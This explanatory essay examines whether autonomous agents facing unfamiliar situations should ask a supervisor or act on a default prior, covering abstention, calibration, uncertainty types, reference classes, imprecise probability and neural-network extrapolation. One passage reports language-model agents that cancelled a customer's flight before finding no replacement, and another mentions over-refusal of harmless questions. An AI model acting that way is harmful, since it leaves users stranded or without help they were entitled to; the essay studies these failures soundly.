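# Whether an autonomous agent should ask for help or fall back on a default prior in unfamiliar situations

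## What can an agent do when nothing it has learned fits the situation?

An autonomous agent is a computer system that pursues a task by choosing its own actions, without a person approving each one. Examples include household robots, software that handles refund requests for an online shop, and language models that book flights. Most such agents learn from experience. They form beliefs, which are estimates and rules that hold for particular kinds of situation (if the courier lost the parcel, refund the customer). Sooner or later, the agent meets a situation to which none of its learned beliefs applies. Researchers often call such a situation "out-of-distribution" because it lies outside the range of cases in the training data. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses the plainer word "unfamiliar" for any situation that does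 not resemble the agent's earlier experiences.

When nothing it has learned fits the situation, an agent can withhold an answer and ask a supervisor, either a person or another system, for guidance. Or it can act on a default prior, an estimate that ignores the details of the situation, such as the average over all its past cases. The two designs differ in the resources they require, the mistakes they tend to cause, and how far the agent's reported confidence can be trusted.

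### How a match fails

A simple agent compares the situation with what it has stored and acts on the best fit. Case-based reasoning, an old method in artificial intelligence, works this way. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) divides it into four phases: the agent retrieves relevant past cases, reuses their contents, revises the solution to suit the new problem, and retains the result as a case for later. *Memento* (2025) applies the method to a language-model agent. At each step, the agent retrieves a case from memory based on the current state, and the language model adapts it into an action.

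In a hypothetical example, a shop's agent receives 1,000 refund requests, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar. In its past records, 90% of requests were legitimate. Only 60% of the unfamiliar requests are legitimate, but the agent doesn't know this and has no records from which to work it out. Wrongly approving a request costs the shop 40, wrongly refusing one costs 20, and asking a supervisor costs 5.

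Suppose one of the 100 comes from a customer who bought a concert ticket and a T-shirt together. The concert has moved to another city, and the customer wants a refund for the ticket but wants to keep the shirt. The agent checks the features it normally uses: type of product, days since purchase, reason, and condition of the goods. It then checks its learned beliefs. The one about lost parcels applies only if a delivery is missing, the one about damage only if something is damaged, and the one about changes of mind only if the customer sends everything back. None of them applies, so the agent has no estimate to act on while the customer waits.

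Some designs explicitly detect when an agent lacks the knowledge to continue. Soar, a cognitive architecture (a general program structure for problem solving), acts through "operators", which are bundles of rules that propose, evaluate and carry out a step. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) lists three situations that lead to an "impasse": no operator is proposed, several are proposed but Soar lacks the knowledge to choose between them, or one is selected but Soar lacks the knowledge to apply it. Soar records the type of impasse in a new working state, where it tries to resolve the problem. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), it can also store the solution as reusable knowledge, which can help it avoid the same impasse later.

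*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that an ordinary statistical model returns a prediction for every input, including inputs very unlike anything in its training set. A case-based agent can have the same problem, because some stored case is always the most similar one, however poor the resemblance. An agent can choose between asking for help and falling back on a default only if it has some way to detect that the match has failed.

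### Why wider training does not close every gap

Even an agent trained on more kinds of situation can meet one that its training doesn't help it judge. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a work surface holding only mugs and ingredients. In use, a vase stands on the surface. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even good, and all three possibilities are consistent with everything the robot experienced in training. More computation on the same data will not show which is true, because the data contain no information about how good or bad breaking the vase would be.

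Designers could add vases to the training data, as Plaut grants, but they would have to think of every such object beforehand, and the list has no end. The world also changes after training stops, so an agent can meet a situation that was not possible when its designers collected the data. Hendrickx and colleagues add other causes of unfamiliar inputs, such as broken sensors and deliberate attempts to mislead the model. A deeper problem is that the agent may not know everything that can happen. Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) observe that learning methods often assume the possible states and actions are known from the start, whereas new evidence can reveal possibilities the agent was unaware of.

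An agent built on a large language model would probably steer around the vase, because it has been trained on a great deal of text in which people care about their vases. Plaut accepts that AI systems sometimes generalise correctly beyond their training, but he claims that some changes bring an ambiguity that the training data cannot resolve. Broad training reduces the number of such cases. Those that remain mostly depend on local facts that general text doesn't contain, such as whether this particular vase is an heirloom or is about to be thrown away. The concert ticket is another such case, since the answer depends on what this shop agreed with this promoter.

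### Four responses

The agent can answer from the default prior. In its records 90% of requests were legitimate, so it puts the chance for this one at 90% and approves. The customer gets an immediate reply and staff spend no time on the request. However, the agent has treated an odd request as a typical one, and nobody may notice. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a payroll agent that is told to give Sarah a bonus, but not which Sarah, how much or why. The paper argues that if the agent fills the blanks with defaults, it makes an implicit decision on the user's behalf. It usually does so silently, leaving no record of the assumption for anyone to challenge.

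Back-off is a less drastic version of the same idea. The agent has no belief about tickets sold with T-shirts, but it may have one about event tickets, or about services that the seller changed after the sale, and it uses the estimate for that wider class. If it has no estimate for event tickets either, it widens the class again. If it keeps widening until the class is "all requests", it is using the default prior. Each widening gives the agent more past cases to average over, which helps when a narrow class has only three, but it also discards more of what made the request unusual, and the added cases may have nothing to do with concerts.

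A fallback action is a cautious step that the agent takes without an answer to the task, such as holding the payment or stopping to wait. Plaut describes this as following a policy that is safe but may not earn much reward. Someone must have established beforehand that the action is safe, which depends on when the agent takes it. Stopping a car does no harm in a car park but might on a motorway. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, observed language-model agents that cancelled a customer's flight as instructed, found no suitable replacement, and only then stopped and reported a problem, leaving the customer without a flight.

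Finally, the agent can ask a supervisor. In the model that Plaut and colleagues study, the supervisor (they write "mentor") demonstrates what they would do in the current state, and the agent learns from this without trying the dangerous alternatives itself. In other designs, the supervisor takes over the task completely. Either way, someone who knows more than the agent must be available. Asking also combines well with a fallback action. Because people take time to reply, Plaut recommends that the agent act cautiously until help arrives. In the shop example, the agent would hold the payment while a colleague looks at the ticket.

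### Abstaining, deferring and refusing

Two words for these responses are easy to confuse. Abstention means that the agent returns no answer or declines to act on the task. Deferral means that it passes the decision to a supervisor or asks the supervisor what to do. An agent that holds the payment and notifies nobody has abstained without deferring. The formal literature on machine learning makes the gap visible. A model with a "reject option", as Hendrickx and colleagues define it, outputs either its prediction or an empty symbol:

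$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \emptyset & \text{if the model rejects its prediction} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the input and *h*(*x*) is what the model would have predicted. The symbol ∅ leaves open what happens next. A person may pick up the case, or it may sit in a queue. (Learning theory has its own version, a learner that may output "I do not know", which a later section takes up.)

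A third option is to ask a clarifying question. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish this from deferral because the agent keeps control and only seeks missing information. The shop's agent would be deferring if it asked the manager whether to pay, but asking the customer for a booking number is only clarifying. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian design an agent that pauses and can then do either. It blocks its next step, names what is missing, and then asks for it, runs one limited check, or hands the case over. The task stays open throughout.

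From here on, abstention refers only to cases of missing knowledge, not to refusals of harmful requests. Much of the literature groups the two together. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, whether because the request is harmful or because the model doesn't know the answer. That makes sense in a survey of chatbots, where the two can look alike from outside. But an agent that declines to forge a receipt may understand the request perfectly well, and more information about receipts would not change its answer. Similarly, a model that turns down a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one (over-refusal) has misjudged the harm, which is no evidence about how it handles gaps in its knowledge.

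### Calibration, coverage and false confidence

Many agents attach a number to their answers. The number is calibrated if it agrees with how often the agent turns out to be right: among all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Lin and colleagues write this as

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p,$$

where *c* is the stated confidence, *Y* = 1 means that the answer was correct, and the equation must hold for every value *p* that the agent uses. The property is weaker than it sounds. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any constant predictor whose constant equals the true average. A default prior is a constant of this sort, so good calibration over all cases together proves little about the unusual ones.

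Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles itself instead of abstaining or deferring. (In statistics, the word also means how often a predicted range contains the true value.) If the refund agent answers every request from its learned beliefs or the default prior, its coverage is 100%. If it asks about each of the 100 unfamiliar requests, coverage falls to 90%. Lin and colleagues describe the usual way to control coverage, which is to have the agent answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to reduce errors among the remaining answers. How well this works depends on how reliably the confidence score ranks cases the agent would get right above those it would get wrong.

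False confidence is confidence beyond what the agent's evidence supports, whether or not the agent expresses it as a number. The refund agent might state 90% confidence for each unfamiliar request, or it might approve them all without stating any. In both cases it would be right on 60 of the 100. The agent can't detect this problem from its records because they cover past requests, and the problem is with new kinds of requests.

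### Uncertainty that information can remove

Whether asking for help is useful depends on why the agent is uncertain. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would settle the question about Swahili, but no practical source of information would settle the one about the coin. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that a language model's epistemic uncertainty can be reduced by training it on more informative examples or by giving it suitable examples along with the question.

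A single probability hides the difference. Let α be the chance that a coin lands heads. One agent knows that the coin is fair, so α is exactly 1/2. Another knows nothing about the coin and treats every value of α between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To predict the next toss the second agent averages over all those values:

$$\Pr(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Both agents initially report a probability of 1/2 for heads. If they then see ten tosses that all come up heads, the first still reports 1/2, while the second, updating by Bayes' rule, moves to 11/12. The agents were in very different positions from the start, but their initial reports didn't show it.

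Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that how ignorant an agent is may not matter if it must decide at once, because only the probability enters the decision. It matters when the agent can wait, decline or look for information. Their coin-tossing example also assumes that the coin stays the same. They note that if somebody may have swapped it between tosses, judging one's own uncertainty becomes difficult too. An unfamiliar situation is rather like a swapped coin, so the agent's estimate of its own ignorance may fail too.

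Whether uncertainty counts as reducible or irreducible depends on what the agent can find out. A customer's honesty may look like a matter of chance to an agent that sees only the refund form, but the agent can check it if a colleague can telephone the promoter. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, stress this for agents that talk to people, since a clarifying question can make seemingly irreducible uncertainty reducible. They also show that specialists disagree about the definitions. For example, a learner may have ruled out every hypothesis except that an event always happens and that it never happens. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain.

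The distinction is still useful for choosing a response. Lin and colleagues match an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, and a missing fact with a search or a deferral. They note that an agent cannot tell from one overall score which of these it needs. But it is hard to get two separate scores. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across a wide range of methods in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean that they put every case in the same order).

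## What does a default prior claim about a new situation, and when is the claim justified?

An agent that falls back on a default prior still makes a claim about the new situation. When the refund agent gives the concert customer's request a 90% chance of being legitimate, it treats the shop's past requests as evidence about this one. Whether they are good evidence depends on how the agent arrived at the number and why it needed a default.

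### Where the number comes from

The simplest default is the average over past cases. An agent with no past cases can instead give each possibility the same probability if it knows no reason to favour one. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where a chance of 1/3 for each door is hard to dispute.

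Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession joins the two ideas. If *s* of *n* past requests were legitimate, the probability that the next one is legitimate is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no records, the rule gives 1/2. After three legitimate requests out of three it gives 4/5, and after 900 out of 1,000 it gives 89.9%. In effect, the agent adds one imaginary legitimate request and one imaginary illegitimate one to its records. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the agent initially treats every possible rate of legitimate requests as equally likely. The ignorant coin-tosser used the same rule to reach 11/12 after ten heads.

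The philosopher Rudolf Carnap generalised the formula to *k* categories:

$$\frac{s_j+\lambda/k}{n+\lambda}.$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the number of past cases in category *j*, and λ is the number of imaginary cases, which the agent spreads evenly over the categories. Setting *k* and λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With a large λ, the agent needs many past cases before its estimates move far from equal probabilities. Carnap wanted a logic of induction, and his critics object that logic does not determine the value of λ.

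Back-off replaces the equal split with an estimate from a wider class. Let *m* be the rate of legitimate requests in that class. For a narrower class with *s* legitimate requests out of *n*, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{s+\lambda m}{n+\lambda}.$$

Suppose *m* is 0.9 for all requests and λ is 10. If the shop has had three requests about event tickets and only one was legitimate, the agent estimates (1 + 9)/13, or 77%, instead of the raw 33%. With 100 legitimate requests out of 300, the estimate falls to 35%, because the class's own data now outweigh the prior. With no ticket requests at all, it is 90%. A hierarchical model repeats this at every level, so *m* itself comes from the next class up. The shop can also estimate λ from its records. If lost parcels, damage and changes of mind all have similar rates, a new class probably does too, so λ should be high, but it should be low if the known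 classes differ widely.

### Keeping the spread as well as the mean

A default can include a statement of how wrong it might be. Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models that predict a quantity from measurements at similar inputs, do this automatically. The designer chooses a prior mean μ, a prior standard deviation σ, and a length ℓ over which similarity fades. With a single exact measurement *y* at distance *d*, and a common choice of similarity function, the prediction has

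$$\text{mean} = \mu+\rho\,(y-\mu), \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2(1-\rho^2), \qquad \rho = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}.$$

Suppose a thermometer reads 30 degrees, and the designer has set the prior mean to 20, the prior standard deviation to 5 and the length scale to 10 kilometres. At the thermometer the model predicts 30 with no uncertainty. Ten kilometres away it predicts 26.1 with a standard deviation of 4.0. Thirty kilometres away it predicts 20.1 with a standard deviation of 5.0, which is practically the prior again, because the measurement has almost no influence at that distance.

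A default that kept only the mean would report 20 degrees for the distant spot, exactly as it would for a place where a hundred thermometers had all read 20. (Ordinary neural networks fall back on something else, which the next section describes.)

The variance that predictions return to far from the data is still the designer's assumption. A spread of five degrees may suit a plain but be far too small for a mountain. Whether predictions return to the prior mean also depends on the similarity function. If the designer assumes a straight-line trend, predictions far from the data follow the line instead.

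The hierarchical refund model also has a spread. In its standard form, with *m* = 0.9 and λ = 10, the rate in a new class has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of nine percentage points. The probability that the rate is 60% or lower is about 1%, so the true rate for the unfamiliar requests is possible under this model but very unlikely.

### Is the new case like a random draw from the old ones?

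The argument for acting on the shop's average has four premises:

1. The agent needs a probability that this request is legitimate.
2. It knows nothing that bears on the answer, except that this is a refund request.
3. The new request is exchangeable with the past ones. That is, the agent's probability for any pattern of legitimate and illegitimate requests depends only on how many there are of each, and not on which request is which.
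4. The record of past requests is long, and 90% of them were legitimate.

If all four premises hold, the new request can be treated as a random draw from the pile of requests, and a probability close to 90% is reasonable. That conclusion depends mostly on the third premise.

Under an exchangeable prior, which treats individuals alike, observing one individual can change the probability for another. Carnap's work gives an example with three individuals, each of which may or may not have some property. He gave equal weight, 1/4, to each possible count (none, one, two or all three have it), and divided each weight equally among the arrangements with that count. The probability that the third individual has the property starts at 1/2. If the first turns out to have it, the probability rises to 2/3, just as in Laplace's rule. Carnap treated the individuals alike because he thought a difference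 in labels alone should not matter, though a difference in quality might.

An unfamiliar request differs in some quality from those the agent knows, or the agent would have recognised it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's symmetry assumptions are hardly truths of logic, and no probability assignment can respect every symmetry at once. Someone therefore has to decide which differences to treat as mere labels that don't affect the probabilities.

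Selection makes this worse because the agent uses its default only when no learned belief applies, so it applies the default to requests that are unlike the old ones. Suppose 810 of 900 familiar requests are legitimate, in line with the records, but only 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones are. The rate over all 1,000 is then 87%. An agent that knew this rate and used it as its default would still overestimate the rate among the unfamiliar requests by 27 percentage points.

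The premise does hold in some cases. If a server fault wipes the details from one request in ten at random, the agent can't match those requests to any belief, but they are still a fair sample of all requests, so the overall average is the right estimate. A better default is also possible for odd requests. The shop could keep a separate record of requests that were unfamiliar when they arrived and their outcomes, and after some months the average for that record should be near 60%. This requires someone to find out how the odd requests turned out, and next month's odd requests have to be legitimate about as often as last month's.

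Choosing a better reference class runs into the reference-class problem. The concert request belongs to several classes at once: refund requests, requests about event tickets, requests about bundles, and requests from people who want to keep part of an order. Each class may have a different rate. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for those who define probability as frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probability as personal degree of belief, have versions of it. Back-off has the same problem, because whoever drew the tree of classes already chose which ones to use. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for a system that makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual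 case. An agent with thousands of odd requests and known outcomes might benefit from these tools, but one facing its first concert ticket request has no data to apply them to.

### Equal chances depend on the list

The principle of indifference needs no records, so selection among past cases can't bias it. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities, even when it has learned nothing new about the concert customer. If the agent divides requests into legitimate and illegitimate, the customer's request has a 1/2 chance of being legitimate. If it splits the illegitimate requests into honest mistakes and fraud, the chance drops to 1/3. It could just as well keep the illegitimate requests together and split the legitimate ones into those where the goods are faulty and those where the seller changed the terms, which would make the chance 2/3.

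The same problem arises for continuous quantities, which have no obvious list of possibilities. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Spreading confidence evenly over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot. The same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, but spreading confidence evenly over face areas gives them a 1/4 chance. Spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

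The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to defend the principle of indifference by requiring the same answer for every equivalent way of stating a problem. This requirement doesn't always determine a unique assignment of probabilities. Defenders also argue that any unequal split would imply knowledge the agent doesn't have. But an equal split does too, because it treats one particular list of possibilities as the right one.

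The choice of categories matters less as data accumulate. With 900 legitimate requests out of 1,000, adding one imaginary case per category gives an estimated legitimate share of 89.9% with two categories and 89.8% with three. An unfamiliar class has no data, so the choice of categories determines the estimate.

### Is having no belief possible?

Many Bayesians, who represent belief by probabilities, would reject the whole comparison because they think an agent always has probabilities to act on. On the betting interpretation, an agent's probability for a claim is the price at which it would take either side of a bet on that claim. A coherent agent (one whose bets can't add up to a certain loss) always has such a price. Holding the payment and asking a manager are also actions, and the agent takes them because of its probabilities. On this view, "no learned belief applies" describes only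 how the agent organizes its beliefs.

One answer is that being undecided differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two options will take whichever becomes slightly better. A manager who was indifferent between approving and refusing the concert refund would approve it if that saved a penny, whereas an undecided manager would ignore the penny and telephone the promoter.

A probability of 1/2 also doesn't behave like suspended judgment. If an agent has no idea whether either of two unrelated requests is legitimate and assigns 1/2 to each, it must assign 1/4 to the claim that both are legitimate. But it has no more evidence about the pair than about each request, so it seems to be suspending judgment about the pair too, with a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

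Suspending judgment also takes more than lacking a belief. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, points out that cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Thinking about the question isn't enough either. In one of Friedman's examples, a man starts to wonder whether someone's mother once sat on a jury, but the plumber calls and he forgets about it. He has considered the question and has no belief, but unlike someone who recognises that they have no idea, he hasn't suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspension is an attitude in its own right that represents the question as undecided. By this standard, a refund agent that searches its beliefs and finds nothing hasn't suspended judgment unless it also represents the question as undecided.

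Friedman (2017) argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* that a person suspends judgment about a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. That would make asking for help a natural part of suspension. The equivalence looks too strong, because most people have no view on whether the number of stars is even, and few are inquiring into it.

Another of Friedman's arguments concerns the exact length of a table. There are uncountably many possible lengths, and the laws of probability require an agent to give most of them a probability of zero. But before any evidence comes in, the agent should be free to suspend judgment about each one, so suspending judgment can't simply mean having a probability between zero and one. Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, agrees that no precise probability amounts to suspension but rejects this argument for it. An agent in the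 table example already knows the full range of possibilities and that exactly one of them is true, like a woman who knows that her lottery has uncountably many tickets and one winner. Del Rio contrasts her with a man who holds a mystery ticket and doesn't know whether it belongs to a lottery at all. The refund agent knows that the concert request is either legitimate or not, so it is better informed than the man with the mystery ticket.

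A Bayesian can reply that a full probability model records ignorance in how much its probabilities change with new evidence. Two people might both assign a probability of 1/2 to heads, one because they know the coin is fair and the other because they know nothing about it. After ten heads in a row, the first stays at 1/2 and the second moves. Philosophers call this resistance to change resilience. The reply also fits the Gaussian process, whose variance increases with distance from the data. It is a good reply to anyone who wants an agent to represent its own ignorance, but it works only if the model gives some probability to the truth.

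Suppose the refund agent's model contains a single rate of legitimate requests for the whole shop. After 1,000 records the agent estimates this rate at 90%, give or take one percentage point, and 10,000 records would narrow the margin to 0.3 points. The agent applies the same figure to the concert ticket because its model contains no other. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. The 90% estimate is extremely resilient, but it is thirty points too high for unfamiliar requests, and more records of familiar requests would make it more resilient without making it more accurate. Bayes' rule only moves confidence among the hypotheses in the model, so an agent that follows it can become very confident in the best of them even when all of them are wrong.

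### Ranges of probability

Another proposal, imprecise probability, represents a state of belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. For a coin known to be fair, every member assigns 1/2 to heads, while for a coin of unknown bias, the members' probabilities cover every value from 0 to 1.

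*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) illustrates the appeal of giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. No statistics cover the case, and it has no symmetry that would let you apply the principle of indifference. Answering with a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest than answering 54%.

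Elga nevertheless argues against ranges. An agent whose probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80% is about to be offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and bet B does the reverse. Together they guarantee a gain of $5, so refusing both is foolish. An agent with a single probability would never refuse both, because A is favourable whenever the chance of rain is below 60% and B whenever it is above 40%. For the agent with the range, each bet is favourable at some probabilities in the range and unfavourable at others. Many of the decision rules proposed for such agents allow them to refuse both bets. A rule that forces a choice, such as acting on the midpoint of 45%, brings back the precision that the range was meant to avoid.

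Defenders of imprecise probabilities have two replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least one rule for using them forbids refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged in an erratum, but the rule leads to odd choices in other problems. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's requirements on a sequence of choices are too strong. The dispute is about an agent that has to take or leave each bet with no chance to learn more. A refund agent that can ask a manager can also treat a wide range of probabilities as a sign that the question is worth asking.

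However, learning something can also widen a range of probabilities, so a wide range doesn't always mean that evidence is missing. The philosopher Roger White imagines a fair coin and a statement about which you know nothing. Someone who knows whether the statement is true hides the heads and tails markings, then writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. Before the toss, your probability for heads is exactly 1/2. The coin lands with the statement facing up, which means it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads now runs from 0 to 1, and the same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up.

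An agent can also assume too little to learn. If its probability for a hypothesis starts out covering everything from 0 to 1, it still does after any ordinary evidence, because the committee always contains members whose priors are extreme enough to offset that evidence. *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* (Vallinder) suggests that the problem is general. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids it. The back-off formula shows how a range of priors can avoid it. If λ is 2 and *m* takes every value between 0 and 1, the estimate for the next request covers that whole range when there are no cases. After nine legitimate requests out of ten, it runs from 75% to 92%. The range narrows because λ is fixed, which limits how much any committee member's prior can outweigh the evidence. So ranges reduce how much an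 agent has to assume about a new situation, but it still has to assume something in order to learn.

### When the agent lacks the concept

All these methods attach numbers to possibilities the agent can describe, but sometimes it can't describe the one that matters. Innes and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned which seeds and fertiliser to use for barley. One year the crop comes out deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus has infected it and that fungicide would protect future crops. The agent had no variable for fungus and no action for applying fungicide, so it had not given fungus a low probability, a probability of 1/2 or a wide range of probabilities. On Friedman's account, it couldn't even have suspended judgment about fungus, since nobody can be agnostic about something they can't grasp. Planting more barley would probably not have taught it the concept.

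A designer could add a catch-all for unknown causes. In *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) consider one with infinitely many hidden variables. They object that these variables have no explicit meaning, so the agent can't use them to explain where its understanding stops or to ask for help. They let an expert supply the missing concepts instead. Their agent keeps a diagram of the factors it knows about, the actions it can take, and how these affect its reward. The expert watches and speaks up only if the agent has done badly enough for long enough, then names an action that would have been better, which may be one the agent was unaware of.

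The agent learns that its picture is incomplete when it finds a contradiction. Suppose the expert recommends different drugs for two patients who look identical to the agent. Since the agent assumes that the expert is always right, it infers that the patients differ in some way it can't represent, and asks what the difference is (it might be a gene, for example). Similarly, if the same known circumstances bring different rewards, the agent asks what else affects the reward. If it can't find any effect of a factor, it asks what that factor influences.

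Once the agent has the concept of the gene, it uses a default prior again. It has no past observations of the gene or evidence about what causes it, so it starts from its original prior, which favours simple explanations by penalising each additional cause. For everything else, it carries over what it had learned as new priors.

Innes and Lascarides tested this on randomly generated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables, averaging the results over 100 runs. The agent started out aware of one action and one outcome and had 5,000 attempts. It reached the best policy in all three problems. On the largest, where the differences were clearest, it reached that policy faster than a version that discarded its data and returned to the original prior at each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the agent learned more slowly and ended up with a worse policy, because the expert never mentioned the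 last few useful actions.

Innes and Lascarides also prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls within the expert's tolerance, however little the agent knew at the start. The proof assumes that the agent never discards a possible causal structure to save computation, and that the expert is cooperative and infallible.

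## What do neural networks fall back on when an input is unfamiliar?

Unlike a Gaussian process, an ordinary neural network has no designer-chosen mean to return to when an input is unfamiliar. It passes the input through layers that each multiply the incoming numbers by learned weights, add learned constants called biases, and apply a simple nonlinear function. It does this for every input, so it gives an output for the concert ticket just as it does for a lost parcel. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that outputs for unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a single value that can be calculated from the training data beforehand. Researchers had long expected such outputs to be erratic and overconfident.

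### The best answer without looking

That value is the "optimal constant solution", the prediction that would have done best in training if the network had to give the same one every time without seeing the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct answer for training case *i*, *N* is the number of cases, and 𝓛 is the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The input doesn't appear in the formula.

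The constant depends on the loss. For a network that predicts a number under squared error, it is the average of the training answers. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving the correct class a low probability, it is the share of each class in the training data. If the shop trained such a classifier on its refund records, the constant would be a 90% probability of "legitimate", which is the default prior. A network that predicts both a mean and a spread falls back on the overall mean with a wide spread, so its output at least reflects some uncertainty.

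Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. They trained each network on one kind of input and then gave it another, such as clip art after product photographs, or blurred faces after sharp ones. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a simple separate model to tell them apart from the training inputs. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the network's predictions were to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions and two network designs, convolutional networks and transformers. The text result is weaker evidence because, to make the shift larger, the researchers kept only those Amazon reviews from new customers that the network had misclassified. A network tends to be less sure of misclassified reviews anyway.

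### Why the input stops mattering

A layer computes σ(*W*φ(*x*) + *b*), where φ(*x*) is the signal from the previous layer, *W* and *b* are the layer's weights and biases, and σ is a nonlinear function. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, signals from training inputs mostly pointed in a few directions, and the weights had become tuned to those directions. Signals from unfamiliar inputs pointed partly in other directions, which the weights hardly transmitted, so *W*φ(*x*) shrank, especially in the later layers. The biases stayed the same size because they don't depend on the input, so they came to dominate the output.

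Suppose the last layer of a refund classifier adds a bias of 2.2 to the signal from the request, then converts the sum *s* into a probability that the request is legitimate, using 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). A suspicious request of a familiar kind produces a signal of −4, and the classifier outputs 14%. An equally suspicious request of an unfamiliar kind might produce a signal of only −0.2, and the classifier would output 88%, close to the 90% it would output with no signal at all.

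When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the network's output closely matched the best blind guess, though there is no obvious reason the leftover constants should produce that match. Networks that predict a spread predicted a larger one as inputs became less familiar. This would not be explained by unfamiliar inputs simply making every output smaller, a possibility the researchers also considered. Their mathematical account is less complete because it covers only simplified networks and yields the right constant only if the training cases closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

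The drift fails when an unfamiliar input produces a strong signal. Kang and colleagues slightly altered images of handwritten digits to mislead the classifier. These adversarial images produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. They also tested a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but scattering random bright and dark pixels over them moved the estimates away from it, to higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network treated the rough texture as wrinkles. They don't claim to know in general when the drift will occur.

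### High confidence far from the data

An earlier proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, supports the opposite conclusion. It applies to networks whose nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (a "ReLU"). Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input. If you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region with no outer edge and stays there. The gap between the top class's score and the others then grows in proportion to the multiplier. With two classes, a gap of 2 means 88% confidence and a gap of 20 means practically 100%, so a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions can't catch these inputs.

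The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover photographs, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues tested photographs too, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. On new photographs of the same kinds, the network's average confidence in its top class was 95%. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, it was 80%. Confidence fell, as expected from the drift towards the constant, but it stayed far above the constant, which here is 10% for each class.

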